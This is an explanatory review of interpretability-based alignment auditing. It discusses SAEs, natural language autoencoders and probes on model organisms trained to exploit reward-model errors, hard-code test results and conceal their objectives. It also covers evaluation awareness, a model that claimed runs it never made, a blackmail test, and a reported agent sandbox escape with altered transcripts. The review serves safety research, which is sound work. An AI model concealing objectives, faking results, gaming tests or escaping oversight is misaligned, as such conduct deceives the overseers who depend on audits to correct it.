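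SAEs were one of several techniques in the auditing game, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) recounts that teams identified the objective by inspecting active latents. However, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the SAE's training data included the synthetic documents that taught the model about the reward-model errors. Most SAEs would lack this advantage in an audit. A developer investigating an unexpected tendency also has the model's training data, but doesn't know which part of it matters. The game also had only four teams and several techniques, so it cannot show how much the SAE added.

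Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They first trained it on the same documents, which describe 52 invented biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited 47 of these biases, and finally to avoid admitting that it exploited them. The model also learned to exploit the five biases left out of the preference training, which is good evidence that they had implanted a general objective and not just a list of habits.

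They examined the new model with a standard SAE that had not been trained on the documents. For each latent, they added up its activity at the start of the model's answers, then inspected the 20 most active. One was active wherever the model exploited a bias, for example when it gave a number needless decimal places or recommended a film, and also on the documents about the biases. In the original Llama, however, the same latent was active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry and machine learning. An auditor would probably have seen a label such as "technical content" and looked no further. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew which biases had been planted when they found the latent, and say they are unsure it would have helped a team that did not.

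Two ways of prompting the original model outside its usual assistant role exposed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but neither worked on the copy once it had learned to conceal its objective. The two models shared an objective and a set of documents but differed in their base models and later training.

People cannot play the same game twice, so Anthropic researchers built an automated investigator with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that it solved the game in 13% of attempts and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many parallel attempts raised the success rate to 42%. If attempts failed independently and the pooling always recognized a correct answer, four attempts would be enough to reach 43%, so either the attempts tended to fail together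 or the pooling often missed the right answer.

None of these results shows how often an audit would flag a harmless model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, which made them easier to catch. With so few models, the 95% confidence bounds allow a true detection rate as low as 37% and a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

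### AuditBench

*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), is a much larger test. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular settings. For example, some models favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and others write programs that contain the expected test results instead of solving the problem.

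Half the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents that described it. The team then trained every model not to confess to its behaviour. The milder version of this training gave the model evasive answers to imitate, and the stricter version also penalized confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of implanting them and the two kinds of concealment training gives the 56 models.

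The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. Seven of these tools were black-box, using only the target's text, and five were white-box, using its activations. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The team ran each configuration 16 times on each target, for more than 11,000 runs in all. Since every target had an implanted behaviour and the scoring did not penalize wrong guesses, the scores measure how often the agent finds a behaviour, not how often it raises a false alarm.

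The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, and in 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% with the three best tools. All three were black-box tools that used a second language model to write many varied inputs for the target. Without the second model's inputs, the same techniques did no better than chat. A white-box tool that steered the target towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

The SAE helped little on any of the four kinds of model. For this tool, the team ran each target model on 50 general questions and took the 50 most active latents at each token. They removed latents that concerned only grammar or formatting, along with tokens whose latents had no common theme. The agent saw descriptions of the remaining latents.

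Whether white-box tools helped at all depended on how the team had trained the target:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with chat alone (average of five) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 6.7 points better |
| Conversations | Milder | within 1 point |
| Documents | Stricter | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Stricter | 3.8 points worse |

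If the benchmark had included only the first kind of model, access to activations would have looked useful. On the last kind, no tool of either type beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

The SAE did seem to help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE. It saw latents related to AI governance and criticism of government, then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias appeared. If the SAE had no effect, a gap this large in its favour would occur in less than 1% of comparisons, but the team selected this example from 56 models, so the gap could still be due to chance. Several other tools did better on the same model. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations,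 and in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

### From evidence to a finding

A tool can provide useful evidence without making the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and find three causes.

Agents may rarely use the tool they are given. In two thirds of the runs where agents had one of the simpler black-box tools, they never called it. Agents with this simple version succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the tool's automated version reliably exposed.

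A tool can also distract the agent. In one configuration, the agent could read summaries of another automated auditor's conversations with the target. Agents that read them questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents followed these false leads.

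The third cause matters most for SAEs. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, and the SAE surfaced a latent described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The connection is obvious to someone who already knows about the hard-coding, but the agents missed it and asked general questions about puzzles and code.

The same difference affects evaluations of a tool without an agent. Sheshadri and colleagues told a model the hidden behaviour and had it judge whether each of the tool's outputs pointed to that behaviour. In a harder test, a model that had not been told the behaviour had to guess it from the outputs. Only the harder test resembles an audit. Deconvolution benchmarks give reference-free methods a similar advantage when they use the true proportions to label the components those methods return.

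The SAE's poor result therefore has several possible explanations. The agent may have been too weak to understand the descriptions, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. The 50 general questions may not have activated the relevant latents, since some of the behaviours appear only in narrow contexts. The SAE itself may also have been unsuitable. Goodfire had trained it on the original Llama, so it had no latent for anything that later training added, just as a deconvolution reference may lack a cell type present in the sample.

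Better results may not come from what a tool extracts from the activations, either. *Pando* (2026) tests this with models that follow a planted decision rule, such as when to buy a car. An agent sees ten of a model's decisions and has to predict others. Some models explain their decisions truthfully, some give no explanation and some give a false one. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as every white-box method. White-box access helped only when the tool isolated the attributes the decision depended on. A white-box tool should therefore be compared with a black-box investigation that has the same budget, since some of the tool's apparent benefit may come from prompting the model more effectively.

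### The behaviour is known, but not its features

Researchers who plant a known direction in a model can compare it with a latent by cosine similarity. When they instead train the model to show a behaviour, they have no known direction to compare, because they chose the behaviour but not how the network produces it. Training may have created a new feature, strengthened an old one, or changed many features slightly.

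*LLM Forensics* (2026) separates latents that respond selectively to a backdoor's trigger from latents that can remove or induce the behaviour. It concludes that a backdoor may be divided among latents with different roles, only some of which are useful for controlling it. The paper also cites work on triggers that make a model switch language, which found that they redirect the model's existing language features instead of creating a separate mechanism.

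If an auditor finds a latent for the trigger but not for the response, nobody can tell whether the SAE has recovered one feature out of two or one out of twenty. Success in an auditing game shows that some latent gave a useful clue, but that latent may be a blend, like the "technical content" latent in the rebuilt model. Failure is just as hard to interpret, because the model might not represent the behaviour as a feature at all. Implanted behaviours can therefore measure how useful a decomposition is to an auditor, but they can't measure recovery of the true features as synthetic activations can.

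### Traces that fine-tuning leaves behind

A laboratory can damage cells while preparing a spike-in, and a method might then detect the damage instead of the cell type. Fine-tuning, the further training that researchers use to implant a behaviour, poses a similar risk. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied this risk in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had been trained on false facts about baking, some to give dangerous financial advice, and some to avoid revealing a secret word.

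For each model, the researchers ran the original and fine-tuned versions on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the implanted behaviour and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. For a model trained on baking, the differences corresponded to tokens such as "cake" and "precision". Adding the difference to the model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data.

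An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could ask each model five questions. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models, and in 82% without asking any questions. An agent without the results did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can reduce its error by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the trace with the original model's. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and better on ordinary text in two of them, as we would expect from overfitting.

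This makes narrow model organisms an unreliable guide to tendencies that arise naturally. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces after broad training on varied conversations, which is closer to how a developer trains a released model. Their method also compares the model with an earlier version that lacks the behaviour, and such a version may not exist for a natural tendency. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours will help with natural ones.

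Implanting a behaviour can also have accidental effects. The AuditBench team searched its transcripts for behaviours it had not planted and found that some target models continued past the end of their answers and wrote the user's next message. This happened in a fifth of the transcripts, nearly all from models with the stricter concealment training. An error in the training data was the cause, and the team corrected it, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An agent comparing one of the faulty models with a normal one could easily have mistaken the extra user messages for the hidden behaviour.

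### How much depends on the training method

AuditBench cannot fully separate how a behaviour was implanted from how strongly the model shows it, and stronger behaviours are easier to find. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for strength. In models with about a billion parameters, they implanted three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to mention submarines in military contexts. They trained 61 models using seven methods, and adjusted each method so that, with few exceptions, models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

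White-box tools still exposed habits much more easily under some training methods than others, and the ranking of the methods changed with the habit, tool and base model. Models were among the hardest to expose when the team had worked the habit into the preference data of their normal training, which is closer to how an unwanted tendency might arise. Rewriting the training data for the submarine habit also made it harder to find, although the models mentioned submarines just as often. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, at least for the cake beliefs.

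The team then trained new models to imitate the outputs of the first ones. Activation oracles exposed the habit in 16.3% of tests on the new models, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models. The new models learned from another model's ordinary answers, so they may lack the stylistic traces of artificial training data.

SAEs gave so little valid signal in these experiments that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results. The evidence that training methods matter therefore comes mostly from other tools. Training methods probably affect SAE results too, since SAEs use the same activations, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

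In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) looked for side effects that might explain the variation. They gave Llama 3.1 8B one of three biases in medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 versions of the model. All three white-box tools, including descriptions of active SAE latents, helped the auditing agent with the racial bias, but steering the model towards honesty made audits for the age bias less successful.

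The side effects of training were correlated with how much the tools revealed, but the direction differed between the two biases. Among models with the racial bias, a white-box tool gave more relevant readings for those that had kept more of their medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). Readings were less relevant for models with the gender bias that had kept more of their conversational ability (correlation −0.40).

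Researchers also disagree about whether to make model organisms more realistic by mixing unrelated data into their training. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much as possible, because even one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones greatly weakened the traces. Szablewski and colleagues mixed unrelated and relevant data in equal amounts and used activation oracles to compare eight pairs of models. Mixing made the habit harder to find in two pairs, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing, because it made the models' written reasoning less like the original model's in all six comparisons. Their models had almost no activation traces to begin with, perhaps because the training data included cases without the trigger, where the normal answer was correct. Mixing may therefore be worthwhile only for models that have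 traces to remove.

Wang and colleagues prefer to average the weights of the biased model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_biased

In a model with the age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 hardly changed how often it chose the biased answer, while its other abilities moved back towards those of the original model. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to meet the team's standard. Researchers might therefore be able to use q to control the strength of an implanted behaviour. Auditing the same model at several values of q would show how strong a bias has to be before a tool detects it. But lowering q also weakens the traces of fine-tuning, so researchers would have to measure those traces at each value of q to know whether the tool was detecting them or the bias.

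## What can a safety auditor conclude from a decomposition?

An auditor who searches a model's latents for signs of deception may report any of three findings, each of which needs different evidence: that the model represents deception, that this representation causes it to deceive people, or that it has no such representation.

### Presence, cause and absence

To establish that a model represents a concept, the auditor has to show that a latent responds to the concept rather than to the words that usually accompany it. The latent should activate on new texts that express the concept in unfamiliar wording and stay inactive on texts that share only the vocabulary. It should also do better on both tests than latents from a null control. A latent that passes may still be harmless, because a model summarizing a spy novel, for example, ought to represent deception even though it isn't deceiving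 anyone.

To show that the representation causes a behaviour, the auditor has to change the representation and see how the model's output changes. The intervention should keep the latent within its natural range and affect the output more than an equally large change in a random direction.

One good example can establish that something is present, and one good experiment can establish a cause. But a claim of absence covers every latent, every layer and every situation in which people might use the model. Nobody can examine them all, so the auditor needs to know the search's sensitivity, which is how often it would succeed if there were something to find.

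### What finding nothing is worth

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden tendency to deceive, and that an audit has a sensitivity of 80% and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless models. The auditors flag 80 of the deceptive models and miss 20. They also flag 45 harmless models and clear 855. Deceptive models therefore make up 2.3% of those cleared (20 of 875) and 64% of those flagged (80 of 125).

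If 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive, an audit with a sensitivity of 9% flags only nine of them. In this example, 91 of the 946 cleared models (about 10%) are deceptive, compared with nine of the 54 flagged models (about 17%).

| Probability that a model is deceptive (illustrative) | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 10% | 10% |
| After finding nothing | 2.3% | 9.6% |
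| After a positive finding | 64% | 17% |

At the lower sensitivity of 9%, finding nothing is barely worth reporting. That figure comes from synthetic experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, in which most SAE designs recovered at most 9% of the true features when some were much rarer than others. It shows how low the sensitivity could be, but it isn't an estimate for any language model. Nobody has measured the sensitivity of an SAE-based search for deception in a real model.

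To lower the probability from 10% to 1%, an audit must have a sensitivity of about 91%, given the same false-alarm rate. Showing that sensitivity is that high takes many tests. Even if auditors found the implanted tendency in all 29 model organisms they tested, they could be only 95% confident that the sensitivity was above 90%. The model organisms would also have to resemble the real case in how strong the tendency is and how training produced it.

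A broad search makes positive findings less informative. If an auditor examines 20 latents and each has an independent 5% chance of looking suspicious in a harmless model, at least one will look suspicious in 64% of harmless models. If the search also flags 80% of harmful models, a positive finding would raise the probability that a model is harmful only from 10% to 12%.

Three steps must succeed before an auditor finds anything. The SAE must have learned a suitable latent, the audit's texts must activate it, and someone must recognize what it means. If each step succeeds half the time when the earlier ones have, the search has a sensitivity of 12.5%. In AuditBench, agents failed at the last step when they saw a relevant latent but still missed the hard-coded test results.

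### Rare features and the unexplained part

Rare tendencies are a problem for the first two steps. If a model deceives users in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing an example, so even a perfect SAE would usually have no deception to detect. A model might also misbehave rarely on purpose, to avoid detection in tests that are much smaller than its eventual use. Anthropic now tests whether its models can do this.

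A rare feature could also go unnoticed in an SAE's reconstruction error. Suppose the SAE explains 85% of the variance, and a feature is active on one token in 10,000, where it accounts for 10% of the variation in the activation. The feature then contributes 0.001% of the total variance. The unexplained 15% is 15,000 times as large, so it could contain this feature and thousands like it.

The auditor can calculate the unexplained part of an activation exactly by subtracting the reconstruction. But finding deception in that part would require either labelled examples, which an unsupervised method was supposed to make unnecessary, or a second decomposition, which would leave its own error. To report honestly that a search found no deception, the auditor therefore has to state the layer, the texts and the share of variance it covered.

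### What Anthropic reads in its own models

Most published examples of a developer using such tools on its own released models in 2026 come from Anthropic. They often concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use and may not mention its suspicion.

The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest of these models. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts, the score was 6 or more, which meant that the internal readings connected the model's awareness of being evaluated to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%.

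This definition includes a causal claim, but a judge who compares a transcript with some internal readings can see only that the two are consistent. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. Suppressing the representation and repeating the audit would test the causal claim more directly. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for signs of deception, notes that Anthropic ran alignment tests of this kind on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and argues that outside evaluators need enough access to do the same.

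Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a similar investigation in more detail. The investigator was a Claude model using a natural language autoencoder (NLA). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) had introduced this tool in May. An NLA consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, as in an SAE, but an NLA represents the activation as a paragraph instead of a weighted sum of latents.

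An NLA is therefore not strictly a decomposition, but it raises the same question about fit. The NLAs in the paper explained 60% to 80% of the variance, yet their texts contained many false statements about what the model had read. One text about a passage on Korean historical records, for example, named a source that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false statements stayed about the same even as training improved the reconstruction. Statements were more reliable when they described general themes rather than details, or when they recurred over several tokens.

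### Knowing that a result was made up

In one case from the Mythos 5.1 card, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. It told the user that the second of its two strategies won decisively "in my runs", but it had no way to run code in that session. At the tokens where the model made this claim, the NLA's text included the phrases "never actually ran it in the session" and "inventing a narrative". Anthropic concludes that the model knew it was presenting false results.

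The transcript confirms that the runs never took place, but it is harder to establish whether the model represented this fact. The part of an NLA that writes the text starts as a copy of the model under study, so when given an activation about test results in a chat, it might itself infer that the results were invented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think such inferences are less likely when the NLA sees only one activation, but they call this speculation.

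The card's discussion of the case gives no error rate and no causal test. A useful control would be sessions in which the model had run the two strategies and reported the outcome in the same words. If the NLA also described those results as invented, its description of the original session would be little evidence that the model had invented its results. To show that the representation influenced the answer, the researchers would also have to change the representation and see whether the model became more honest.

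The choice of transcripts limits the conclusion further. Anthropic applied the NLA mostly to transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged. People reviewed the patterns that a Claude model had grouped together and found no sign of significant misalignment. Such a review can help explain known incidents, but it can't show how often the same thing happens in unflagged transcripts.

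### Checking for evaluation awareness

In the May paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues went further in testing their claim that NLAs detect unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. For each transcript, they obtained NLA texts at 50 random tokens of the model's responses. They counted the model as aware in that transcript if an automated grader found a reference to a test in any of these texts. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 texts.

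They then changed how likely the model should be to suspect a test:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare test transcripts with ordinary use | More than 5% counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% for Claude Code sessions |
| Steer the model towards or away from awareness | The measure rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations |
| Rewrite test prompts to be more realistic | The measure fell or stayed level on all 11 evaluations |

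On seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model never mentioned a test. But the 4% for ordinary use came from only two of 50 sessions, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%, so evaluations only slightly above 5% are not clearly different from ordinary use. Small errors also add up, because a transcript counts as aware if any of its 50 texts mentions a test. If one text in 100 did so by mistake, about 40% of transcripts would count as aware.

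Steering works like a spike-in. The researchers derived a direction from prompts stating that the model was being tested, added it in known amounts, and saw the NLA respond. This is good evidence that the NLA can detect such a signal, but the signal that arises without steering may be weaker or take another form. The realism check is also ambiguous. Rewriting a chemistry question as a message from a laboratory removes the format that identifies it as a benchmark, so the NLA might be detecting that format rather than a belief about being tested.

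The study also found that the NLA can miss awareness of being tested. In an evaluation of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the model's output explicitly mentioned a test more often than the NLA detected awareness. The randomly sampled tokens often fell outside the sentence that mentioned the test, but even for tokens next to that sentence, the NLA's output did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model is aware.

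Figures for Mythos Preview from April 2026 suggest a similar problem. *Evaluation Awareness*, part of a public summary of the system card, reports that white-box probes found awareness the model didn't mention in 6.5% of audit turns. The model mentioned awareness without a clear internal signal in 0.8% of turns, and both signs appeared in 0.3%. The probes therefore clearly detected awareness in only about a quarter of the turns where the model stated it.

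If they also caught a quarter of the unspoken cases and made no false alarms, the model would have been aware in about 25% of turns. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the figure would be about 8%. Neither estimate is reliable, since another 9.4% of turns had ambiguous readings, but the gap between them shows how much a reported rate depends on error rates that nobody has measured.

Anthropic also used an SAE on Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the summary, lists "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" among the labels given to its latents. The researchers used gradients to estimate which latents mattered for an output. A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change to a latent, so a causal claim still needs an experiment that changes the latent.

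### From a reading to its cause

The audit of Opus 4.6 shows how reading a model's internals can lead to independent evidence. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the NLA's texts referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. Across five transcripts with different languages, the texts repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and rarely mentioned others.

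This led the team to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Because the training data exist independently of the NLA, this finding supports the team's suspicion much more strongly than another reading of the same activations would. Retraining the model without those examples would show whether they had caused the behaviour.

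In a simpler experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a causal effect. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. This supports the claim that the model's representation of the reward affected its answer, though only in an artificial setting.

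### Google DeepMind's negative results

Developers don't always have such readings when they need them most. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that the outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, some of which the agents had altered. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and Henry found no mention of activations in their 91-page report. He partly blames immature interpretability tools, citing a December 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that most such tools "struggle on today's important behaviours".

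That team had reduced its work on SAEs earlier in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision with an experiment on a practical safety task, recognizing when a user's request to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B has a harmful purpose. Some harmful requests contained jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless ones contained dangerous-looking text but asked only for something like a word count.

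The researchers trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. A linear probe on the full activation was nearly perfect on both familiar and new prompts. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit even the training data, and a probe on about 20 latents worked on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on new ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected SAEs to help with the new prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

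Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. It did significantly worse on the new prompts than the same kind of probe trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore discarded information about harmful intent, or at least made it harder for a linear probe to use. An auditor who searched only the latents could miss signs of harmful intent that a probe on the original activations would detect.

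The results don't show why the SAE failed. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be correct and the successful probe could be combining many concepts. Or the model may have such a concept that the SAE did not learn. Smith and colleagues considered the result bad news for practical use either way.

The team wouldn't have changed direction because of this experiment alone. Other groups had found that SAEs did no better than simpler methods at probing, steering, or removing knowledge from a model. The few successes against proper baselines mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a large advance, tasks where they won should have been easier to find. It also doubted that a model has one true set of concepts for an SAE to recover.

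The team still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained failures. Its own SAE had exposed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless datasets, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before comparing the probes, which may have helped the linear probe by taking away false cues. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that simpler methods can also find flaws in datasets.

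### Detecting the known and discovering the unknown

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that the negative results come from testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task. Detecting harmful intent starts with a concept the researcher has already chosen. Other methods are strong on such tasks, and an SAE starts at a disadvantage because its reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation. An SAE is useful instead because it lists concepts the researcher didn't choose in advance. Peng and colleagues point to studies that used SAEs to find out which concepts predict whether people click on a headline, or which ones a model represents while it adds two numbers.

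The distinction explains why a method can perform worse than a linear probe and still be useful. A discovery is a lead that researchers can check by other means, so a false one wastes time but need not mislead anyone for long. Low sensitivity is also tolerable when any new lead is welcome. But an auditor who finds nothing can't rely on this argument, because an SAE can suggest many true and surprising concepts and still lack a latent for the one that matters.

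The auditing game is a fair test of Peng and colleagues' view, because a hidden objective is the kind of unknown concept they have in mind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit errors in reward models. They trained an SAE and an NLA on general text that did not mention those errors, and gave both to an auditing agent. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for their common cause, and it did not reliably help the agent succeed.

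With the NLA, the agent could identify the cause without access to the model's training data. This supports unsupervised discovery in general more than it supports SAEs. However, the NLA had an advantage because the researchers built it from the altered model, whose weights already contained knowledge of the reward-model errors. They had also extended the scoring rules to credit evidence from the model's internals.

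Even the NLA's success depended on the layer. The NLA that revealed the cause used activations from just before the middle of the model. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual habits but never reward models, so an auditor who used only that layer would have found the habits but missed the objective behind them.
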